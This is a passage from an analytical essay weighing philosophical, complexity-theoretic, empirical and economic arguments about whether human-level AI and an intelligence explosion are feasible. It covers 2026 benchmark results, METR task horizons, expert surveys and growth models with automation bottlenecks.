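People built steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat that explained them, and Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith themselves list steam engines among the things mathematicians cannot fully analyse. Likewise, people who train a neural network specify the training procedure and do not need a theory of the skill it acquires. The trained network is a mathematical model of something, but it need not be an accurate model of a brain.

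It is just as doubtful that a machine must predict a person's behavior to have a human-level mind. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a machine's emulation of a mind to a weather forecast, which captures the real weather only partially. A weather model that runs for a month no longer matches the actual weather, but it still produces realistic storms. Likewise, a machine could fail to predict what any particular person will say next and still say things that a competent person might.

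The 2026 essay also answers two arguments that human-level AI is possible. Some defenders of AI cite the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function. Other defenders argue that the brain is a physical system and that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith call the claim about simulation an unproven conjecture, and add that simulating a brain would require the exact starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure.

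They also concede a good deal in this exchange, since they are strict materialists and do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if known. They finally reply that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one possible course of events and could not predict an open world. But a person also lives through only one course of events, and a simulation that behaved as one competent engineer might behave would satisfy Chalmers's first premise.

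### A proof that learning is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof comparable to Turing's. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to have a formal proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They concluded that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that AI systems built in the near future can at best be "decoys".

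Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, restates the problem behind the theorem. A learner receives examples drawn from a distribution D, which pairs situations with human behaviour. It must find a program A, no longer than a given length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the size of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The program has to beat the guessing rate by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations grow more complicated, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The learner may also fail on most attempts, as long as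 its chance of success shrinks no faster than that. This is a very low standard, so a proof that no efficient learner can meet it would be striking.

The proof connects learning to a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. The input is a set of examples, each pairing a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which. An efficient learner would make this easy, because one could run it on the examples and test whether the program it found beat a coin toss, which would happen only in the first case. Since the task is hard, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learner exists.

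The proof depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that certain problems have no fast general solution, a conjecture related to P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The second, which Guerzhoy criticises, is that the learner must succeed for any distribution D. The theorem's informal statement concerns human behaviour, but the proof allows D to be arbitrary. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary, since a record of human chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess. A learner could succeed on data like these and still fail on the artificial cases that make the general problem hard.

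Guerzhoy shows that every step of the proof still holds if one replaces "human-level AI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs. The conclusion would then be that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. The proof does establish that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

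Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, describes the theorem as showing that learning a model of human cognition is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models", a qualification that the headline claim lacks. Practical learning systems always include such assumptions. Networks designed for images, for instance, have a structure that suits natural pictures, which makes them much easier to train on photographs than on arbitrary data. Nobody knows whether an equally suitable structure exists for human behaviour in general, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that one does.

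Guerzhoy also considers whether the proof might be repaired by arguing that people can carry out algorithms, so perhaps some human behaviour is unlearnable. For example, if someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, no learner could predict the resulting text. But other people couldn't predict it either, and nobody considers them less intelligent for that. A successful repair would need a kind of behaviour that is unlearnable and also matters, as well as a mathematical definition of "human-like", which does not exist. Guerzhoy's critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper.

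Even if the theorem were repaired, it would cover only machines that learn from samples of human behaviour, not machines built by copying the structure of a brain.

### Doubts about general intelligence

Some critics think the phrase "human-level machine" is confused, because there is no such thing as general intelligence. For centuries people have transferred mental work to machines one task at a time, starting with arithmetic and moving on to logic, accounting and typesetting. Each machine far exceeds people at its own task and is useless at most others. An advanced economy rewards specialisation, so a general machine would lose to specialised ones even if someone could build it. On this view the human mind is not general either, since animals and machines do many things that it cannot.

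The last point is true but does little to weaken the singularity claim, which requires machines that can do the range of human work, not every conceivable task. The point about markets is a prediction about what people will buy, and does not show that a general machine is impossible. Good's argument would also work equally well with a collection of specialised machines that together did all the work of AI research.

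Chalmers shows how to state the argument for an intelligence explosion without the word "intelligence". The argument requires an ability that helps a system build other systems with more of it, and programming is a plausible candidate. It also requires that some other ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, increase along with the first. Whether abilities are linked this way is a factual question. A machine might become an extraordinary programmer and remain poor at biology, in which case the explosion would still happen but would be limited to a narrow range of abilities.

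The same critics doubt that anyone could copy a mind into a computer. They argue that one human mind cannot fully understand another, and that a faithful copy might require a simulation of brain chemistry that no computer could manage. The first reason fails because copying does not require understanding. A clerk, for example, can copy a letter in a language he cannot read. The second reason is more serious, and it bears directly on Chalmers's case for human-level machines.

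### Arguments from emulation and evolution

Chalmers gives two positive arguments for the first premise. In the emulation argument, he reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be a human-level AI. By "machine" he means a system, like the heart or the liver, whose parts interact according to laws. Someone who believes that a nonphysical mind steers the brain could deny that the brain is such a machine. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical interferes with the brain in a way that nobody could reproduce.

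The second premise is the weak one. Chalmers argues that computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, and that biology keeps advancing. The first reason shows at most that an emulation is possible in theory. If the emulation had to track every particle, Landgrebe and Smith would be right that nobody could obtain the data. A defender of the premise therefore has to claim that a much coarser copy is enough, perhaps one that records neurons, their connections and some of their chemistry.

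An emulation may not need to copy every molecule of a brain. Heat constantly jostles the molecules in a living brain, and people go on thinking normally, so thought cannot depend on the exact position of each one. Landgrebe and Smith reply that drugs and brain disease show how easily a partial disturbance damages the mind. This is evidence that an emulation must get the chemistry roughly right, but it doesn't show that every molecule matters. Some errors may also be tolerable. Rapaport observes that human-level ability is a range, and an emulation that misremembered its source's childhood could still fall within it. Nobody yet knows how coarse a sufficient copy could be, so the prediction "before long" remains a guess.

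The emulation argument also supports only part of the singularity claim. A more accurate emulation is just a more faithful copy of a brain, and Chalmers acknowledges that better copying does not by itself lead to greater intelligence. Emulations might run faster or help researchers find another method, but going beyond the human level would require that other method.

His evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. This inference is weak because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a billion billion, its inhabitants would look back on an unbroken line of ancestors, just as they would if intelligence were common. The existence of humans is therefore weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce.

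Other species provide better evidence. Crows and octopuses evolved considerable problem-solving ability independently, and humans would exist whether or not they had. So at least the steps up to that level probably did not require exceptional luck. Language and abstract reasoning have appeared in full form only once, so there is no comparable evidence for them.

Guerzhoy (2026) uses the point about luck to argue against claims of intractability. If producing beings with human-level language is computationally intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Anyone who holds that physical processes produced the human mind has to accept one of these. The second is not absurd, since only planets where it happened have anyone to notice, but it is a lot for an argument against AI to assume.

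If evolution needed luck to produce intelligence, people might have to search for an immense time to find what it found by chance. That undermines the "before long" in Chalmers's conclusion but not the claim of possibility, because anything that has happened must be possible, however unlikely it was. Evolution built a mind from ordinary matter, with no model of it and no plan. Anyone who argues that artificial minds are impossible in principle has to explain which part of that process people could never reproduce.

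### What each argument would rule out

The arguments differ in what they would exclude if they were sound.

| Argument | What it would rule out | What it would leave possible |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's Chinese Room | Understanding that comes from running a program | Any level of performance |
| Landgrebe and Smith on will and consciousness | Machines with a will or conscious experience | Any level of performance |
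| Lucas and Penrose | Digital computers that match human mathematicians | Artificial minds that use other physical processes |
| Dreyfus's regress | Everyday skill in programs made of written rules | Skill in systems that learn |
| Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems | Software with the full range of human abilities | Capable software in restricted fields |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Learning human-like behaviour from examples | Emulation and other methods |

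An argument against machine minds counts against an intelligence explosion only if it shows a limit on what machines can do. A machine without consciousness could still design its successor. So could a machine without a will, even though it would have no reason of its own to improve itself. A chess program pursues a win without wanting one, and people could instruct a machine to design a better machine.

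To rule out a singularity, the arguments about performance would also have to cover the work of developing better machines. A computer that missed puns and misjudged emergencies would fall short of the human level but might still write excellent software. Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output. If progress stops there, machines could still speed up the development of better machines, but the pace would be limited by how fast people could check their work.

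## Arguments that human-level machines are too hard or too far off

Many critics accept that a human-level machine is possible but doubt that anyone will build one soon enough to matter. They need only a reason to expect slow progress, which is easier to find than a proof of impossibility. But when they predict that machines will fail to do something by a certain date, events can prove them wrong, a risk that Lucas and Searle avoided.

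### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published a critique of Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, by AI Impacts, sets out the premises of their argument. A human-level machine needs the right software, not just faster computers. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045.

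Allen and Greaves's main argument was what they called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to describe it. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes the central passage, which contrasts a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where evolution and experience have refined each circuit individually. Allen and Greaves concluded that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Kling suspects that the same is true of cancer research and macroeconomics.

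A brake of this kind slows progress without stopping it. If each new level of understanding takes twice as much work as the one before and the amount of research stays constant, the tenth level takes 512 times as long as the first. If research effort instead doubles every ten years, a new level arrives about every ten years. The date of human-level machines therefore depends on how fast research effort grows and how many levels remain. Allen and Greaves measured neither. AI Impacts concludes that their qualitative claims are hard to evaluate without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

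Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, *MIT Technology Review*, that the brain's design must be simpler than Allen supposed, because it has to fit in the genome. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetitive. He estimated that it compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that about half of this describes the brain. A separate design for every circuit would take trillions of bytes, so he concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of designs many times, and that someone who understands one copy largely understands the others.

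This is a good argument that the genome does not contain a separate blueprint for every circuit. It is weaker evidence about how long the research will take, because a short set of instructions can be very hard to find or understand. The genome also relies on the chemistry of living cells to build a mind, which years of experience then shape.

Kurzweil later accepted something close to Allen's complexity brake. When the writer Kevin Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, he answered that each additional level of ability takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms. Exponential growth in resources would therefore raise ability only at a steady pace. He still expected human-level AI by 2029 because he thought few levels remained. He and Allen could therefore agree about the brake even though their expected dates differed by decades.

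Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, answered that people can scan and simulate a system they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scan shows how the parts of a brain are connected, but a working model also requires knowledge of how each part behaves. They also expected the same brake to slow attempts to build something from scratch. AI developers have since made most of their progress by training neural networks, with little help from detailed brain science. The brake may still apply to neuroscience, but it has not held back AI in the way they expected.

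### No single ladder

Allen and Kurzweil both assumed that there is a human level for machines to reach. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects this assumption in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. He describes intelligence as a mixture of many abilities, which each species combines differently. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but it is poor at most of what people do well. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly concludes that there is no single scale on which machines could surpass people.

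Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, raised the same objection in 2026, after several technology executives claimed that the singularity was under way. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports their view that AI far exceeds people at some tasks but remains "hopeless at others any child can do".

Kelly makes the strong form of this objection, that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. His examples show only that some minds cannot be ranked, because each is better than the other at something. Other pairs are easy to rank, even without a single scale. If one machine does everything that another does at least as well, and some of it better, the first is more capable. Similarly, "human-level" means matching people across a list of tasks, which many very different machines could do. The term has meaning even if people disagree about which tasks belong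 on the list.

Kelly himself compares machines with people task by task when he predicts that no single machine will outperform people at everything they do. He points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines can outrun and outlift any human, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical activity. He attributes this to an engineering rule that no design can be the best at everything. The rule is sound when resources are fixed, but a machine with much more memory and computing power than a brain might match people at each task despite compromises in its design, even if specialised machines did better.

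The weak form of the objection, that machines gain abilities unevenly, is clearly true. It implies that there will be no period when machines are roughly equal to people, because by the time a machine masters the last human task, it will be far ahead on many others. Two people who agree about the pace of progress can therefore give very different dates for human-level AI, depending on the hardest task each includes in the definition.

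Kelly also expects that very human-like thought will need something like human tissue. In theory a universal computer can carry out any computation, but only with unlimited memory and time. In practice the hardware determines which kinds of thinking run fast enough to be useful. The closer engineers come to replicating human tissue, the harder it is to compete on cost with having a child, which takes nine months. This is a reasonable doubt about brain emulation, but it does not count against machines that do the same work by thinking differently, and Kelly expects many of those.

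### Language models as the wrong route

Since the early 2020s, most of the argument has been about large language models, which developers train first to predict the next piece of a text and then to carry out tasks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (quoted in Alliancy, 2026, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*).

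One of his arguments is about accumulating errors. Suppose that each step of an answer has a probability e of a mistake from which the model cannot recover. The probability that an answer with n steps stays correct is then

(1 − e)^n

If the chance of an error at each step is 1%, an answer with 100 steps stays correct 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 steps almost never does. This calculation is correct, but it applies only if the model cannot fix its mistakes. A model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again can fix many of them.

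LeCun also argues that text contains too little about the physical world. He compares the text used to train the largest models with what a small child sees. The text comes to about 10^14 bytes and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about the same amount. LeCun therefore favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what actions will do. His comparison is a good reason to expect systems trained on text to have trouble with physical work, but it is weaker evidence about software or mathematics, where much of what people know is already in writing.

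The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training examples, and that developers need to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. In August 2026, The Week reports, he also cited employers who boast that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly rehire people. Developers now routinely connect models to programming tools and proof checkers. Marcus regards such combinations as support for his view and, if he is right, current systems already include the remedy he recommends.

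People on both sides agree that these systems lack several abilities that human workers have. One is continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills on the job. A standard model can use whatever is in its current session, but the work does not change the model itself. Bostrom, who sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, compares such a model to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Developers can let a model save notes and read them the next day, but this helps more with facts and instructions than with skills that are hard to put into words.

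Machines also need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving system needed many orders of magnitude more practice. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, expects automated AI researchers to close this gap quickly, since humans show that more efficient learning is possible. He also thinks an efficient learning method would carry over from one field to another. But the human example doesn't show how long it would take to find such a method.

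Until someone finds it, progress depends on training data. Machines can generate their own data where a computer can check the answers. In mathematics, for example, they can produce a huge number of problems, keep the solutions that pass, and train on those. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues that machines cannot generate much of the knowledge behind AI research this way, because it exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. He imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. Even then, he argues, developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt would fail, and they would have to learn how to use this new kind of data.

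Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI laboratories, told Transformer that human expertise is already the main constraint. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, for example, but few good ones are available. Davidson replies that the market will find a solution, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Reed expects these frictions to lengthen the process by several years, so his objection is stronger against forecasts of a transformation within months than against the singularity claim in general.

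### Benchmarks in 2026

Sceptics often point to tests that people pass easily and machines fail. One such test was ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It puts players in unfamiliar game-like environments, where they must work out what to do. Humans can solve all the environments, but the best frontier model at the time of release scored 0.5%. On 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30%.

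On 3 September, ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects every developer's model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps available as it plays. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, while the higher one shows what the model can do with support designed for it, which is closer to how a company would use it. ARC Prize did not claim that either result amounted to general intelligence.

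Progress in mathematics was also fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had meanwhile corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish the best systems.

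AI systems have since produced results that nobody already knew. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, describes an OpenAI proof from October about matrix multiplication, the basic operation of modern AI. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as a power of n, and the proof lowers the best known upper limit on that power from about 2.37 to 2.25. Independent mathematicians have written up the argument and extended it.

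In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Other claims from the same weeks are less secure. Bauschard notes that no outside expert had yet checked any of six papers a Google system posted in one day.

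### Task horizons

METR tries to measure directly how long a job a machine can handle, which test scores do not show. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This 50% time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

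METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and its collection had too few tasks longer than 16 hours. Beyond that length, the estimate depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on the model's results.

METR published a new version on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new version includes much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would take to do them. Relying on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week,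 and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working year about 20 months later.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations badly overstate what AI does at work. Test designers choose tasks that a computer can grade as pass or fail, which are tidier than most jobs. Naam cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that its systems complete 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than the METR trend would predict. The stricter success rate explains part of the gap in task length, since models can complete longer tasks if they need to succeed only half the time. But it does not by itself explain the slower growth. The data cover only four months at one company, but they are evidence about the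 work that matters most to Good's argument.

### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update also included tasks without a simple right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The likely cause is that developers train these systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and works best where success is quick and easy to check. The same problem affects METR's separate study of Anthropic. That study found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes, it used an index of easily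 checked tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgement in a more realistic setting. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, so the answers were not available in print. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

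Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Even so, the study separates the ability to carry out experiments from the ability to produce research that experts accept, which a single score would combine. An agent with only the first ability will speed up human researchers but cannot yet replace them.

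### What experts expect

Surveys of experts give different impressions because their questions differ. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academic researchers, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question gave no date and covered only one method, so someone who expected a new method to succeed in 2030 could have given the same answer. Newspapers and critics nevertheless often cite the figure as a forecast that human-level AI is far off.

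In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other predictions, when artificial general intelligence would arrive. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' two answers suggest roughly a 40% chance by 2050, although medians do not combine exactly.

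Under this survey's demanding definition, a system has to do better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one would delay the date. The Institute has also found that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. This is a reason not to treat 2050 as a cautious date, though it does not prove that 2050 is too late, because benchmarks are weighted towards work that a computer can check.

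### How the sceptics' predictions have done

Some sceptical claims have failed. Kelly wrote that there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth in machine intelligence by any measure. On METR's measure, the length of the tasks that models complete doubles several times a year. Kelly could answer that task length is not intelligence, and the data don't show that a task twice as long requires twice the intelligence. But he denied that any measure showed exponential growth, and METR's now does. The claim that generative AI can only rearrange what people already know is also hard to reconcile with the matrix multiplication proof.

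An older argument was that general machines were far away because existing ones were narrow. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, a student project at Stanford, applied it to Deep Blue, which could only play chess, and to Watson, which answered quiz questions. GPT-6 Astra does research mathematics, writes software and plays games it has not seen before. Machines are still better at some tasks than others, but this argument for a long delay fails now that a single machine can do many things.

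Other predictions are still open. Allen and Greaves's prediction runs until 2045. Marcus said in August 2026 that if there is ever a single moment that people remember as the singularity, it will not come this decade. Kelly's prediction that no single machine will do everything better than people is true so far, and tasks that require judgement are the best current evidence for it.

Several claims are too vague to test. Allen and Greaves gave no unit for understanding, so no observation would show that their "complexity brake" had failed. LeCun's claim that language models will not reach the human level is also hard to test, because developers keep adding images, tools, memory and new kinds of training. If such a system reached the human level, he could say that it was no longer a language model, and his opponents could disagree. He would have to specify in advance which additions make a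 system something other than a language model.

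## What growth models say if machines never fully match humans

The objections that human-level machines are impossible or distant count against an intelligence explosion only if it requires such machines. Growth models have no variable for the human level. Their inputs are amounts of work, and a machine adds to the total whenever it does a job more cheaply than a person, whatever else it cannot do. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI progress becomes self-reinforcing once the feedback from AI to AI research outweighs the growing difficulty of that research, which need not happen at any particular level of capability. A defender of the singularity can therefore concede that no machine will ever match a person at everything, and ask how much the missing abilities matter.

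### Machines as cheaper workers

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adapts a standard model of economic growth to include machines that take jobs. Ordinary computers complement people by making human work more valuable, but a computer that can fill a job also replaces the person in it. In this model, computers get cheaper until using one costs less than paying a wage, and there is no particular date on which machine intelligence is invented.

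The yearly cost of using a computer is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices fall, since the buyer could have waited and paid less. If interest is 5% and prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year, a $100,000 machine costs about $40,000 a year to use. An employer then gains by replacing anyone who earns more than that for the same work. Two years later the machine sells for half as much, so the threshold drops to about $20,000.

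For the effect on growth, let h be the weight in production of work that only people can do and m the weight of work that computers do. With Hanson's cautious figures, the economy's growth rate is

(1% + 1.5%·h + 34.7%·m) / (0.5 − m)

The three percentages are the yearly improvement in general technology, the growth of the human population and the fall in computer prices. Since h and m add up to 0.27, any work that people lose goes to machines. This raises growth in two ways. The top of the fraction increases because machine workers get cheaper much faster than the human population grows. The bottom shrinks because a richer economy can buy more machine workers but not more people.

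| Weight of work only people can do (h) | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (before machines take human jobs) | 16 years |
| 0.125 | 4 years |
| 0.05 | 27 months |
| 0 | 18 months |

Hanson gives all of these results except the four-year figure, which follows from the same formula. If the weights of labour and capital are a fifth higher, the doubling time with full automation falls below six months. Sandberg adds that the change from a human to a machine economy could take only a few years.

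The 27-month case is the relevant one for the feasibility objection. Hanson was thinking of customers who pay extra for a human waiter or entertainer, but the formula gives the same answer if machines cannot do the remaining jobs. People keep a fifth of their former weight in production, and the economy still grows seven times as fast as before.

Hanson kept technology improving at a fixed rate to avoid exaggerating. When he let it improve with production experience, lowering h from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to little more than one. At 0.24, steady growth became impossible and the growth rate rose without end. I put little weight on a result this sensitive, since employers have automated far more than 4% of human work in the past without a similar effect on growth.

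Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* applies the same economics to whole brain emulation. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Employers could train a few emulations intensively and copy the best of them, so skilled labour would no longer take decades to produce. Hanson compares machines to a sea rising over a landscape of tasks, which until now has covered a little more land each year. Because emulations would be about as good as people at most tasks, a small fall in their price would let machines take over many tasks at once. Growth would speed up sharply even if no emulation was more intelligent than the person it copied.

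Hanson also finds a precedent in history. The world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and now doubles about every 15 years. Growth sped up even more in the earlier change from hunting to farming. If it sped up by another 60 to 250 times, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson gives a week to a month, which is too short for his own figures. Two past speedups are limited evidence, but neither required a new kind of mind.

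An emulation is itself a human-level machine, so anyone who accepts the feasibility objection will reject that part of the argument. The objection doesn't rule out the version in which humans keep some jobs, but that version supports less than the full singularity claim. An economy that doubled every 27 months would come close to what Bostrom called Verticality, even without Superintelligence.

### The work that remains

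Hanson's production formula assumes that enough machine work can always make up for a shortage of human work, which favours his conclusion. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) dropped this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, where they treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process more than 200 years old. In a task-based model like theirs, producing anything, including new ideas, requires many different tasks. Machines do a growing share and people do the rest. The outcome depends on how large the machines' share is and on how well automated work can replace the remaining tasks. If it replaces them badly, automated tasks become cheap and plentiful, and the slow tasks limit growth. In one case, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and the economy settles into steady growth even though machines end up doing almost everything.

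Work that people have to do in sequence is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Machines take over a share f of it and finish that part instantly, while the rest takes as long as before. The project then goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − f)

If f is 80%, the project takes 20 days, so it goes 5 times as fast. If f is 99%, it takes one day, so it goes 100 times as fast. Raising f from 50% to 51% speeds the project up by only 2%, but raising it from 98% to 99% doubles its speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program gets when only part of it can run on many processors.

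Most work is less rigid than this, since people can often make do with more of one input and less of another. Economists describe how easily they can do so by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A common formula for output Y is

Y = (0.8·A^ρ + 0.2·H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

A is the amount of automated work and H is the amount of human work. Both start at 1, and automated work has a weight of 0.8. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the first term approaches zero as A grows without limit, and output approaches 0.2^(1/ρ). That limit is 5 when σ is 0.5 and about 2 million when σ is 0.9.

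| Increase in automated work | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.9 | Output at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 154 | 251 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.0 | 7,270 | 63,100 |
| No limit | 5 | 1.95 million | No limit |

At σ = 0.5 the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, so the ceiling is again 5. Hanson's model corresponds to the last column. If the people who used to do the automated work move to the remaining work, H rises to 5 and every ceiling rises fivefold, but extra people don't help when the remaining steps have to happen in order.

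Human work is a bottleneck at both σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.9, but progress stops at 5 times the present level in the first case and at 2 million times in the second. A critic who says only that some essential tasks will stay human has therefore not said which ceiling applies. Early evidence does not help much either, because after a tenfold increase in automated work the two cases reach 3.6 and 6.0 times the present level, a gap that measurement errors could easily hide.

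A low ceiling would also break the feedback loop in the software model. If machines do 80% of research and people do the rest in sequence, research can become at most 5 times as fast, so better software soon stops helping by adding more AI researchers. Once research reaches that limit, each doubling of software would take 1.78 times as long as the last, even at r = 1.2, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

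Acceleration can continue only if machines also take over new tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks machines already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks they can do at all. The paper objects that models without this distinction imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. If that is implausible, many mediocre machine researchers might not replace a good human one either. But if capability rises enough to halve the human share of sequential work every year, the maximum speed of research doubles every year.

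### Feedback across the economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field, such as AI, makes research in others more productive. They identify two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better algorithms make AI systems that do research more productive, these systems design better chips, and the chips run more of them. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more computers and more research. Both loops are weak while people do the research, because money cannot quickly produce more people. Automation strengthens both loops because money can then buy more AI systems to do the research.

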